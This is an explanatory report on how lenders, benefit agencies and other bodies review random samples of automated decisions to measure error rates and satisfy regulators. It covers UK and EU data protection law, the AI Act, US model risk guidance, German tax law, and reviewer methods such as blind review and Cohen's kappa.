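# Human review of sampled automated decisions as assurance for regulators

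## What it means to review a sample of automated decisions

In a sample review, people re-check some of the decisions that software has made. A lender, benefits office, visa service or online pharmacy lets a program decide most of its cases, then has trained staff judge what the right decision would have been in a few hundred of them each month. Organisations use the results for their own quality control and show them to regulators as evidence of how the system behaves in ordinary use.

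Here, an automated decision is one that software makes and puts into effect without a person deciding the case. If a program recommends refusing a loan and a loan officer then refuses it, that refusal is not an automated decision.

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regularly survey firms about their use of AI, which gives a rough idea of how common such decisions are in British finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) covers 118 firms, which reported some degree of automated decision-making in 55% of their AI use cases. In 24% of those, the software made a range of decisions alone and people handled the critical or ambiguous ones. Fully autonomous decisions were involved in 2% of all AI use cases.

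The October 2026 edition asked about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 firms that answered the detailed questions used agents to support decisions. Some 46% had agents that act within predefined rules, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. At most 9% used agents, or expected to use them in the coming year, for sensitive work such as approving customer outcomes. These are shares of firms, while the 55% is a share of use cases, so we can't tell from the two editions whether automated decisions became more common. The low figures for agents also don't mean that people decide most loans, because a model that scores loan applications need not be an agent. In 2024 the most common type of model in the survey was gradient boosting, a statistical technique that long predates agents.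 DIGIT also notes that 94% of firms had AI policies or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and about as many reported periodic reviews of their systems.

### Where the method comes from

Judging a whole batch by checking a sample is a much older practice than automated decision-making. In the 1920s Harold Dodge and Harry Romig, engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories, worked out how to accept or reject a batch of factory goods based on the number of defects in a sample. Financial auditors likewise test a selection of a company's transactions because they can't read them all.

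The closest parallel is quality control of benefit payments. The US food-assistance programme SNAP has had such a system since the Food Stamp Act of 1977, and the anti-hunger group FRAC (2026) describes its original purpose as diagnostic rather than punitive. USDA, the federal department that oversees the programme, reports in its guide *SNAP Quality Control* that states review about 50,000 cases a year in total. Reviewers interview each household and verify its circumstances using several sources. Federal staff then review about half of those cases again. When a state finds an error, it must pay the household what it is owed or recover the excess.

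### One refused loan, from decision to report

Suppose a lender's system makes 100,000 decisions a month, approving 80,000 applications and refusing 20,000. Of these decisions, 2,000 are wrong. In 1,000 of them, the system approves a loan that the lender should not have made under its own policy, and in the other 1,000 it refuses an applicant who qualified. A real lender would not know these error counts, so it reviews a sample to estimate them.

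One of the wrong refusals concerns a self-employed plumber whose customers pay into two bank accounts. The software counts the income from only one, so her total falls below the lender's minimum. The system refuses her and sends her a message within a minute. It also records the data it used, the software version, the reason for the refusal and the time in the decision log, without which nobody could reconstruct the decision later.

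At the end of the month the lender draws 400 entries at random from the log. Every decision has a 1 in 250 chance of selection, and hers is drawn. A reviewer gets her application and bank statements without the system's answer, which is called blind review. In sighted review he would see the answer and accept or reject it. He finds both accounts, adds them together and approves the loan. He and the system disagree, so the case goes to adjudication, where a senior underwriter reads the file and both answers and sides with the reviewer.

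Her ruling becomes the reference decision, which the lender treats as correct when it judges the system's decision. The system's refusal differs from her ruling, so the lender records it as an error in the monthly report. The error rate is the share of decisions in a stated population that differ from their reference decisions, and a typical sample of 400 will contain about eight errors, or 2%. The lender also writes to the plumber and offers her the loan. The UK's data protection regulator asks for much of this documentation in ICO's *Human review*, including a documented sampling method and a log of the decisions that reviewers override, with their reasons.

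"Wrong" in such a report means only that a decision differs from the reference decision, and the people who make reference decisions can also make mistakes. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, measured correctness in its experiment by agreement with labels assigned by human coders, and acknowledges that some of those labels may be mistaken. Judging a decision by its outcome is a different standard, since a loan approval can be sound even if the borrower later loses his job and stops paying.

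The population sampled can change the figure just as much. SNAP's headline payment error rate covers overpayments and underpayments, but it does not measure application denials, according to APHSA's *What to Know About the SNAP PER* (2026). Federal rules, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, call for one sample of active cases and one of "negative" cases, and the payment error rate comes from the active sample. A lender that reviewed only its approvals would find 1,000 errors in 80,000 decisions and could truthfully report an error rate of 1.25%, even though the rate among its refusals is 5%.

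Another problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer and search less carefully for evidence against it. The ICO lists it as a cause of human review that is not meaningful. Suppose the plumber's reviewer had opened the file and read "refused, income too low" at the top. He might have checked the account the software used, found the sum correct and moved on. If he treated every file that way, he would accept all 400 decisions. The lender would then report a 100% agreement rate (the share of reviewed decisions that the reviewer accepts), even though the system makes 2,000 errors a month.

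### Prior approval, routing and appeals

Organisations also involve people in automated decisions in other ways, and regulators and companies often call all of them human review or human oversight. They differ in who picks the cases and when a person looks at them.

| Arrangement | Cases a person looks at | When |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | All 100,000 | Before the decision takes effect |
| Routing | Those that the system scores as uncertain or a rule marks as critical | Before the decision takes effect |
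| Appeals | Those that applicants contest | After the decision |
| Sample review | The 400 that the lender draws | Usually after the decision takes effect |

Prior approval gives every applicant some chance of a correction before any harm occurs. Strictly speaking, a lender that works this way makes no automated decisions. At five minutes a case, 100,000 approvals take more than 8,300 hours a month, which is work for over fifty full-time staff. Carefully reviewing a sample of 400 files, at twenty minutes each, takes about 133 hours, less than one full-time job. Approvers also spend their days confirming answers that are right 98% of the time, which could easily lead to automation bias.

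Routing is cheaper because staff see only the doubtful cases. It would not have helped the plumber, because the software had produced a clear-cut figure for her income, and the routing rule does not send clear-cut answers to staff even when they are wrong. *Beyond accuracy* argues more generally that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, so appointing competent reviewers is not enough.

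A firm can cover this gap by sampling the cases that routing lets through. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) gives an illustrative record for one period of 3,267 events in a fraud dataset. Earlier audits had found 85 errors in 6,643 cases, which was good enough evidence to let the software approve low-scoring events automatically. The evidence did not support automatic blocking, so staff decided the remaining 490 events. They also did 308 diagnostic audits, bringing the total to 798 reviews, or 24.4% of events. The manual decisions protect the people in those 490 cases, but the firm needs the audits to find out how well the automatic approvals are working.

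In an appeals process, the people affected choose which decisions get reviewed. The plumber could have complained if she had known that the software missed an account, but she might just as easily have gone to another lender. Hardly anyone appeals against getting a loan they wanted, so few of the 1,000 wrong approvals will appear among the appeals. The number of appeals is also a poor measure of the error rate because it can rise when decisions get worse or when the complaint form becomes easier to find.

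Appeals still bring in cases that a sample would miss, and some bodies use both methods. The Board of Veterans' Appeals, which rules on disputes over US veterans' benefits, checks a random sample of its draft decisions each month. It separately tracks the outcomes of decisions that veterans appeal to a federal court, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

### Measuring errors and correcting them

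Organisations ask sample review to do two jobs, measuring the error rate and correcting wrong decisions, and a random sample is much better at the measuring. The lender's 400 files will contain about eight of the 2,000 wrong decisions. One month's draw might hold five and another twelve, but either way the lender learns that its error rate is a few per cent and nowhere near 20%. (How closely a sample of a given size pins the rate down is a matter of calculation.)

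Reviewing the same 400 files does very little to remedy wrong decisions. About four of the eight errors are wrong refusals, so four people get their loans. The other 996 people whom the system wrongly refused that month hear nothing, because the lender does not know who they are. Staff would have to re-check half of all refusals, or 10,000 files a month, to find half of them by random review alone.

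Reviewing suspicious cases corrects far more errors than reviewing the same number of cases at random. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) tested a method that ranks hiring decisions by how strongly each one appears to reflect bias. Reviewing the top 5% of that ranking identified 55% of the harmed candidates, compared with 6% when reviewers took 5% of decisions at random. But a targeted sample no longer measures the system's overall error rate, because it contains a much higher share of errors than the system's decisions as a whole. The gain also depends on what the ranking is designed to detect. A method that looks for bias against a group of applicants would not necessarily rank other kinds of error near the top.

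The veterans' board shows how the two jobs can interfere with each other, although its decisions came from judges, not software. In *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues studied a programme there that randomly selected 5–10% of the judges' draft opinions for staff attorneys to check. When the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft. The programme was meant both to measure accuracy and to reduce remands, the cases that come back after an appeal. Even flawless review could have led to corrections only in the drafts the attorneys read, leaving at least 90% unchanged.

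The programme also measured accuracy poorly. The Board advertised an accuracy rate of 94%, which the study judged inaccurate, according to Medical Xpress' *New research finds flaws in veterans* (2019). David Ames, one of the study's authors, called the figure "essentially arbitrary" and said the attorneys who produced it could have been working to reduce errors. In *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, his co-authors Ho and Marcus wrote that the programme gave the Board no incentive to improve and Congress no meaningful measure of its performance. The confusion extended beyond this board. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, a companion study that drew on interviews with senior officials at three federal agencies, found "deep tensions and ambiguities" in what the agencies wanted quality assurance to do.

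A small random sample can still lead to a large correction if the organisation asks why each error happened. GAO faulted the veterans' board for not fully assessing the causes of its common errors. In SNAP, USDA requires a state whose payment error rate reaches 6% to carry out a corrective action plan that addresses root causes, in addition to settling the individual cases.

Suppose a lender reviews a sample of 400 automated decisions and finds that the software missed a plumber's second account and refused the application. Staff can then search the log for every refusal where the applicant had a second account. If that one file leads them to 300 such refusals, they can decide all 300 again while engineers repair the software. This works only for errors that share a cause that staff can look up in the log. An applicant whose wrong refusal resembles nothing in the sample stays refused unless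 she appeals.

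## What regulators ask to be shown

Regulators rarely ask for a sample review by name. Most of their demands fall into the four kinds below, which a sample review may or may not meet.

| What regulators ask for | What the lender's monthly review of 400 decisions supplies |
|---|---|
| A person able to intervene in a case | Very little. Nobody looks at the other 99,600 decisions, and the 400 have usually taken effect already |
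| Continuing evidence of performance | An estimate of the error rate, renewed every month |
| Records that permit inspection | A full file on each reviewed case. The decision log has to cover the rest |
| A named accountable person | Figures for that person to act on. The firm still has to appoint someone |

### A person able to intervene

The UK's main rules on automated decisions are Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, its general data protection law. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* added them, and they have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. They apply when a "significant decision", one with a legal or similarly significant effect on a person, is based solely on automated processing. A decision meets that condition if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision".

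The refusal of the plumber's loan almost certainly qualifies. The lender must therefore have measures that give her information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. All 20,000 applicants refused that month have the same rights. If 5% of them asked for a person to look again, the lender would have to reopen 1,000 files. At twenty minutes each, that would take about 333 hours, on top of the 133 hours it spends on its sample.

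The sample review does not release the lender from these duties. The reviewer who opened the plumber's file at the end of the month took no part in the decision, which the system had made and announced weeks before. The Act treats taking a decision and reconsidering it as separate events. Its law enforcement rules sometimes allow a police force to withhold the four safeguards, for example to avoid prejudicing an investigation, but the force must then reconsider every exempted decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. Lenders do not have the option of replacing the safeguards with a later review.

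Stricter limits apply to special categories of data, such as health or trade union membership. A firm may base a significant automated decision on such data only if the person explicitly consents, or if a contract or a law makes the decision necessary and there is also a substantial public interest. A lender whose software reads bank statements could become subject to this limit unintentionally, because statements can show union dues and payments to clinics.

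It is less clear how much involvement counts as meaningful. In March 2026 the ICO published draft guidance on the new articles, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, and it plans to build a statutory code of practice on it. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* says the draft emphasises that involvement must be active and not tokenistic. The EU's guidelines on its GDPR, from which the UK version descends, apply a similar test. As Metikoš (2023) summarises it in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, the intervention can't be merely symbolic, and whoever carries it out must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

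Uber failed that test in the Amsterdam Court of Appeal in April 2023. The company had deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and argued that a risk team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand after a fraud signal. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the case, the court held that Uber had not shown these investigations to be much more than symbolic. The court also had no example of the team contacting a blocked driver and deciding, after a conversation, whether to make the deactivation permanent.

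A later paragraph of the same summary reports the opposite, that people were meaningfully involved in every case. This looks like a mistake, because Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) also records that the court found the reviews symbolic. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that Uber had wrongly rejected requests for information from three of the four drivers. Metikoš explains that, on the court's reading, drivers were entitled to an explanation of the algorithm only if the decision was fully automated.

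In a much larger case that followed, the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000, citing a "complete absence of human intervention" in deactivations for suspected fraud and low customer ratings, as its French counterpart, CNIL, reported in *Automated decisions* (2026). The incidents date from 2018 to 2022, and Uber has appealed, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber disputes some of the facts, saying that it never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions over suspected fraud were usually brief, according to Euronext's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 966 million automating driver suspensions*.

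A sample review would not have answered the regulator's finding, because if Uber had re-checked 1% of the deactivations a month later, the other 99% would still have had no human involvement. The Kraków case suggests a use for sampling where a firm already has people in the process. Uber needed evidence that its risk team really investigated, and a firm could produce some by sampling its reviewers' files and counting how often the reviewers gathered new facts or changed the outcome.

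Firms can also make automated decisions without realising it. The ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and found that many who used automated recruitment were "likely relying on solely automated decisions", according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that SCHUFA, a German credit agency, was itself making automated decisions when it calculated scores that lenders relied on heavily. The agency is still making those decisions if a loan officer signs off on whatever the score implies.

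The EU's AI Act classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including assessing people's creditworthiness and deciding on public benefits. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system, and they must be aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Reviewers who see 400 finished decisions a month could meet part of these requirements if they had the power to stop the system when errors accumulate, but not if they can only write a report.

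### Continuing evidence of performance

Sample review is most useful when a regulator asks how well the system is working. The ICO's audit toolkit describes a similar process, in which an organisation should document its test plan, including the sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance, and report the results to senior management. If performance drops below the tolerance, the toolkit suggests manual reviews and a fallback arrangement while developers repair the system.

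The toolkit contains no figures for any of these, so the lender has to choose its own. If it sets a maximum error rate of 3%, a typical sample, with eight errors in 400, passes. A sample with 13 errors (3.25%) fails, though the system may have been no worse that month. The lender should decide before it draws the sample whether one such result is enough to trigger the fallback, because afterwards it will be tempted to dismiss any bad month as chance.

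The ICO also expects organisations to guard against errors that reviewers introduce. Reviewers need a manageable caseload and enough independence to influence senior decisions, and the organisation needs a way to overturn the work of "one rogue human reviewer". The organisation should also test the review process on a sample of decisions.

In the EU, the AI Act divides monitoring between two parties. The provider that develops a high-risk system must collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime, and the organisation that uses the system must monitor its operation and alert the provider to risks. Banks can meet the second duty by complying with the governance rules they already have under financial services law. None of this amounts to an obligation to sample decisions at random, although it is hard to see how a lender would learn about its wrong refusals otherwise.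 (The Digital Services Act is more specific for online platforms, which must publish indicators of the error rate of their automated moderation.)

Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, most duties for high-risk systems were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. A lender should check the amended text before telling a supervisor which of these duties already apply to it.

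#### The American guidance and its gaps

In April 2026, US banking regulators replaced their main guidance on models, a 2011 text known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve issued the replacement, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), jointly with two other agencies. It describes "outcomes analysis", which compares a model's outputs with what later happened, and ongoing monitoring of whether the model still performs as expected. It also keeps "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get things changed.

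Outcomes analysis works well for approved loans, because the borrower either repays or defaults, but it is of little use for refusals. The plumber and the other 999 people whom the system wrongly refused never got loans, so no repayment record will show that the lender misjudged them. A reviewer who reads the refused files can find such errors. This is probably a lender's strongest reason to offer a sample review alongside the usual default statistics.

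However, the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies state that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism. They can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor model management. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists several older documents that the agencies also withdrew, including 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

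Its scope is narrow too. A footnote excludes generative AI, including language models, and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance also excludes fixed-rule software that is not based on statistical, economic or financial theory. It does cover conventional scoring models, including non-generative AI.

These exclusions matter in a case like the plumber's. She was refused because the software counted only one of her two bank accounts and got her income wrong. The guidance doesn't cover that step, whether a fixed rule chose the account or a language model read the statements and missed the second one. It would cover only the statistical model that turned her income into a score, and that model may have worked correctly on the figure it received. For anything the guidance leaves out, the bank is supposed to choose controls based on its own risk management practices. Other laws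 still apply, such as the one that requires US lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons, but they don't specify how a bank should monitor a language model.

A sample review doesn't have this gap, because the reviewer judges the final decision regardless of which component went wrong. An American bank could use one to cover the whole process from bank statement to refusal, even though the agencies' guidance covers only one step of it.

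### Random review written into law

The clearest statutory requirement for random review that applies to automated decisions is in German tax law. Since January 2017 German tax offices have been able to assess returns entirely by software. Section 88(5) of the Fiscal Code allows them to use a risk management system, which decides which returns need further investigation, on four minimum conditions:

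- random selection must send a sufficient number of cases to officials for comprehensive examination;
- officials must examine the cases that the system flags;
- officials must also be able to pick out cases for comprehensive examination themselves;
- the authorities must regularly check whether the system is meeting its objectives.

*Artificial Intelligence and Taxation*, a chapter on the German system, explains that the software is meant to detect risky cases to prevent tax evasion. Officials also examine cases selected at random, which shows them what the software misses. A lender can similarly sample decisions that were not routed to human review. Random selection also means that a taxpayer who has learned to avoid the filter may still be examined.

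The comparison with a lender isn't exact, because a tax official examining a return mostly checks what the taxpayer declared, whereas the lender's reviewer checks what the software did with the application. But the official's check should also find errors against the taxpayer, because German tax authorities must take all relevant circumstances into account, including those that favour the taxpayer (Bundestag research paper, 2026).

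The law doesn't define a "sufficient" number of cases, and it restricts publication of the system's details where this could endanger uniform and lawful taxation. The random examinations therefore inform the tax administration and its auditors far more than the public, which can't tell what share of returns officials examine.

Finland's rules on automated administrative decisions, in force since May 2023, are more general. They limit automation to matters that need no case-by-case judgement or in which an official has already made that judgement. Authorities must control the quality of the automated process and deal with the errors they find. The legislation appears to leave the method largely to them, so a Finnish agency could sample decisions at random, rely on automatic checks or combine the two. The agency could then fit the method to the decisions, but weak quality control is harder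 to challenge than a missing random sample would be in Germany.

### Records and a named person

An inspector who doubts the lender's 2% error rate will want to reconstruct how it was calculated. To do so, the inspector needs the decision log, the list of sampled cases, each reviewer's answer and the adjudications. The ICO asks firms to record what a reviewer considered in reaching a final decision, as well as the action taken. Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems must be able to log events automatically, and the organisations that use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The Federal Reserve's guidance also includes documentation and an inventory of models in sound practice.

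Good records of the 400 reviewed cases can't make up for poor records of the rest. If the log omits the software version or the data used, an inspector can't establish whether the sample came from the full set of decisions, and nobody can search for other refusals with the same cause.

The demand for an accountable person is most developed in British finance. Under the Senior Managers Regime, firms assign responsibilities to named executives, and the FCA can act against an executive who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. The FCA commissioned the Mills Review of AI in retail finance in January 2026. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* says that the regime will remain unchanged after the review, as will the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to monitor whether they do.

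Monthly figures from a sample review show that the executive was watching the system. But if they also show a 5% error rate among refusals for six months, and she did nothing, they are evidence against her.

Firms had complained that they couldn't tell how these older rules apply to AI. The FCA responded on 19 October 2026 with *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good practice and areas for improvement drawn from its supervisory work and its AI testing programmes. It concentrates on the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, according to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), a report by the law firm Latham & Watkins. The report advises firms to compare their uses of AI with the FCA's examples and to be ready to produce evidence that they meet its expectations.

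Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, argues that the findings shed little light on what the regulator expects, and he sees a gap in the accountability of senior managers. The FCA has since added a separate page of expectations, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which is also addressed to technology providers and social media platforms. A lender still has to work out for itself how many decisions to review, as is usually the case. The ICO's toolkit, the American guidance and the German statute do not set a sample size or a maximum error rate.

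### The dispute over the human in the loop

"Human in the loop" usually means that a person takes part in each decision or can step in before it takes effect. Jakubowski (2026) reported in February, in *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down*, that industry participants had told the Bank of England the model was breaking down as generative and agentic systems moved into core processes.

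In May, Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, thought it more important to retain overall accountability. On this view, a firm should first make sure that somebody answers for what the system does, and having a person look at each decision is secondary.

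The arithmetic partly supports this view. Even at five minutes a case, prior approval of the lender's 100,000 decisions would keep over fifty full-time staff busy, mostly with confirming correct answers. A firm can also comply on paper by hiring people who click "accept", and a regulator who counts reviewers would not notice. The Mills Review describes a similar shift, in which people move along a spectrum from performing tasks to setting boundaries, granting permissions and overseeing outcomes, according to TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*.

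But this kind of accountability needs evidence. An executive can't answer for an error rate she doesn't know, and for decisions like the plumber's she will only learn it if competent people re-check some of them. The officials' position is therefore a reason to keep people involved but move them from approving every case to measuring the system by reviewing a sample.

The case for also keeping a person in individual decisions is that someone harmed by a decision needs it corrected promptly. An accountable executive may repair the software next quarter, and the FCA may penalise her if she doesn't, but a plumber who needs her van this month needs someone with the power to reopen her file. For this reason, *Humans in the lead* (2026), a LOTI report for London's public services written with the law firm Shoosmiths, insists that human review be timely, meaningful and competent. Biber, who analyses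 the SCHUFA and Amsterdam cases, argues that meaningful human participation is necessary because automated decision-making is a social practice as well as a technical one.

The requirement also gives regulators something definite to enforce. The Dutch authority could fine Uber because nobody had taken part in the deactivations, without having to establish how many of them were mistaken. Under a rule that demanded only overall accountability, it would have had to argue that Uber's managers had governed the software unreasonably, which is a much easier charge to contest.

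The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to inconsistent implementation of meaningful human involvement. A sceptic can take this as a sign that the safeguard doesn't work, while a supporter can reply that regulators have hardly begun to enforce it. The disagreement would be easier to settle with evidence on whether reviewers catch errors when they have the time, authority and information to do so. If they mostly don't, the case for human approval of every decision becomes much weaker, although applicants would still need a way to contest a refusal.

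British law has already moved some way towards the sceptics' position. Before the 2025 Act, people had a general right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. The charity Public Law Project objected in its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill* that the reform would remove this right for all decisions except those using special category data. Most firms may now automate significant decisions if they provide the four safeguards. Article 22D also allows the Secretary of State, with Parliament's approval, to make regulations specifying cases that do or do not count as having meaningful human involvement.

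## Setting the standard for an error and the way a case is reviewed

The number of errors the lender finds depends on what it tells its reviewers to count as an error. Two firms with identical software could report very different error rates if their reviewers had different instructions. The lender should finish these instructions before it draws any cases, give them a version number, and apply any later change only to later months.

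### Deciding what counts as an error

One application can involve several decisions. The system may rightly approve a loan but offer £6,000 when the policy allows £10,000, or charge the wrong interest rate. If the lender checks only whether the system was right to approve or refuse, it will miss these mistakes unless reviewers record them separately. The lender also needs a rule for counting errors when someone applies twice. If the plumber had applied again the next day and got the same answer, the lender would have made two wrong decisions about one person.

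The instructions must also specify which facts a reviewer may use. The plumber sent statements for both of her accounts, so the system had what it needed. If she had sent only one and mentioned the other account by phone a week later, the refusal would have been correct on the file but wrong about her income. To judge the software, the reviewer should use the file as it stood when the system decided, and the lending policy in force that day. He can note later facts in a separate field, because a run of such cases would suggest that the application form doesn't ask about second accounts. SNAP's reviewers use a wider standard and interview households, so they can find errors that no file would show, but each case takes them much longer.

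Reviewers then need separate labels for a wrong outcome, a right outcome wrongly reached and a breach of procedure.

| Finding | Example | In the error rate? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outcome | The system refuses the plumber, who qualified | Yes |
| Right outcome, wrongly reached | The system misses an applicant's second account and refuses him for low income, but his recent bankruptcy ruled him out anyway | No, but he gets a false reason, and the same fault can cause wrong refusals |
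| Breach of procedure | The system rightly refuses an applicant but doesn't tell her that she can ask for a person to intervene | No, though the lender may have broken the law |

Suppose the 400 files contain eight wrong outcomes, twelve correct outcomes reached for the wrong reasons and six breaches of procedure, all in different files. The lender could truthfully report problems in 2% of the files if it counted only wrong outcomes, or in 6.5% if it counted all three. A regulator comparing its 2% with another firm's 6.5% could not tell which system was better without knowing what each firm had counted.

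A severity grade shows how much harm each finding did. The lender might use four:

- minor, where the outcome stands and a corrected letter puts things right;
- moderate, where the applicant got the wrong amount or rate and the lender can fully repay the difference;
- serious, where the system refused someone who qualified or lent to someone who didn't;
- critical, where the applicant suffered harm that the lender can't reverse.

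The review should report the number of errors in each grade. With a single weighted score, a drop in spelling mistakes could hide a rise in wrong refusals.

Organisations may grade harm too low because they don't see what a decision disrupted. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the department that issues Canadian visas, rated the effect of its visa-sorting software on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares this rating with applicants' Reddit posts. One applicant was pregnant and wanted her parents with her for the birth, but Canada had already refused them visas once. The comparison is a little unfair to IRCC, which was rating software that can't refuse anyone, while the posts concern refusals and delays in general. Still, a reviewer at the lender could read why the applicant wanted the money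 before grading the error, because a refusal that leaves the plumber without her van is worse than one that delays a holiday.

### When nobody can observe the right answer

Since refused applicants leave no repayment record, the lender could experiment by approving 200 of the month's 20,000 refused applicants at random and waiting to see who repays. About 190 of them would be people its policy rightly excludes, and some of those would get into debt they can't manage. The results would also take a year or more.

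Statisticians can instead estimate how refused applicants would have behaved from the records of similar people who got loans, a technique that lenders call reject inference. It assumes that people who look alike on file are also alike in ways the file doesn't show. It would fail for the plumber because the software recorded only half her income, so it would match her with people who actually earn that little.

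The reviewer checks whether the software applied the lender's policy correctly. Even perfect repayment data couldn't settle this, because they would only show whether the policy picks good borrowers. For refusals, the reference decision is therefore a human judgement made under the lender's own policy. If that policy sets the minimum income needlessly high, reviewers will confirm the needless refusals, which won't add to the error rate.

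Visa officers have the same problem. They can refuse a visitor if they aren't satisfied that she will leave Canada at the end of her stay, and once refused, she can't show that she would have left. *Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (Nalbandian, 2021) reports that IRCC tracks the adverse behaviour of people it has admitted, but this is evidence only about its approvals.

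Some files have more than one acceptable answer. If the policy asks for "stable employment" and the applicant has been in her job for eleven months, two competent underwriters may disagree. The lender can ask its reviewers whether they would have made the same decision, or only whether a competent underwriter could have made it. Reviewers will record more errors from the same files under the first question, which is stricter. Courts draw a similar line between correctness and reasonableness when they review officials' decisions. The lender could also let reviewers mark a file "either answer acceptable". If they mark a third of refusals this way, the policy is too vague to measure the software against, and the lender should rewrite it first.

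### Blind, sighted and evidence-first review

In blind review, staff first remove the system's answer from the file, along with the refusal letter, the score and any status code that would reveal it. The reviewer reads the evidence, decides the case under the policy and records the reasons. Someone then compares the two answers and sends any difference to adjudication. At twenty minutes each, reviewing 400 files takes 133 hours, plus preparation time.

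Since the reviewer didn't know the system's answer, his agreement is some evidence that the decision was right. But his disagreement doesn't prove an error, because he may be wrong. Suppose the system got eight of 400 sampled decisions wrong, an error rate of 2%. If the reviewer catches all eight but also wrongly overturns 3% of the correct decisions, he adds about twelve false alarms and disagrees with the system in 5% of files. A lender that counted every disagreement as an error, without adjudication, would report more than twice as many errors as its system made.

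In sighted review, the reviewer sees the system's answer and reasons first, checks them against the evidence, and accepts or rejects them. At eight minutes a file, the whole sample takes 53 hours. The lender learns how often reviewers who had seen the answer found grounds to object to it. Automation bias can lead reviewers to accept a wrong answer, so a 99% agreement rate is poor evidence that the system is 99% accurate. How strong that bias is has to be measured by experiment. Sighted review is better suited to checking reasons and letters. A blind reviewer never learns how the system reached its outcome, so he can't spot a correct outcome reached for the wrong reasons.

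Evidence-first review combines the two. The reviewer starts as he would in blind review and saves his answer, which the review software locks. He then sees the system's answer and reasons, and records a final answer. If he changes his mind, he must name the fact that persuaded him, such as a bankruptcy he overlooked and can now point to in the file. A reviewer who writes only "the system is probably right" has deferred to the system without naming a fact.

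At 25 minutes a file, this takes 167 hours, about 33 more than blind review. For a lender that reports to a regulator, the extra time is probably justified, because the locked answers serve as blind results and the later stage catches false reasons and missing notices. The lender must adjudicate every file where the locked answer differs from the system's, even if the reviewer later agreed with the system. Otherwise the report will omit errors that the reviewer first identified but later accepted.

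### Second reviewers and adjudicators

A single reviewer's mistakes are hard to spot because nobody rechecks the files where the reviewer and the system agree. In double review, two people decide the same case without consulting each other. A second review of all 400 files would take another 133 hours, but a second review of a random 80 would take 27 and still show how often reviewers differ.

An adjudicator settles the disagreements. She should see both answers in the same short format, without knowing which came from the system, so that she has no reason to favour it or her colleague. It also helps to send her a random sample of the files on which everyone agreed, because a mistake shared by the system and the reviewers never shows up as a disagreement. When she finds that the policy supports both answers, she should record that and propose clearer wording for the next version.

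An inspector can check this work only if the records are complete. In IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) for a work-permit tool, officials confirmed that the audit trail records each decision the system makes, the exact version that made it and who had authority to decide, and that staff log any override. The lender needs the same for its loan software. For each reviewed file it should also keep:

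- the date of the draw and the file's chance of selection;
- the versions of the lending policy and the reviewers' instructions;
- what the reviewer saw, and in what order;
- every answer he gave, with the time, the facts behind it and the policy clause he applied;
- the type of finding and its severity grade;
- the adjudicator's ruling and her reasons.

### Why 96% agreement can mean nothing

When errors are rare, a high rate of agreement between a lender's reviewers is almost no evidence that they are reliable. Suppose two reviewers each flag 2% of files as errors at random, without reading them. Both will flag the same file 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of the time, and both will pass the same file 0.98 × 0.98 = 96.04% of the time, so they will agree on about 96% of files.

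Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of files on which the reviewers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each flags a file. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. For the two idle reviewers, both shares are 0.9608, so kappa is zero.

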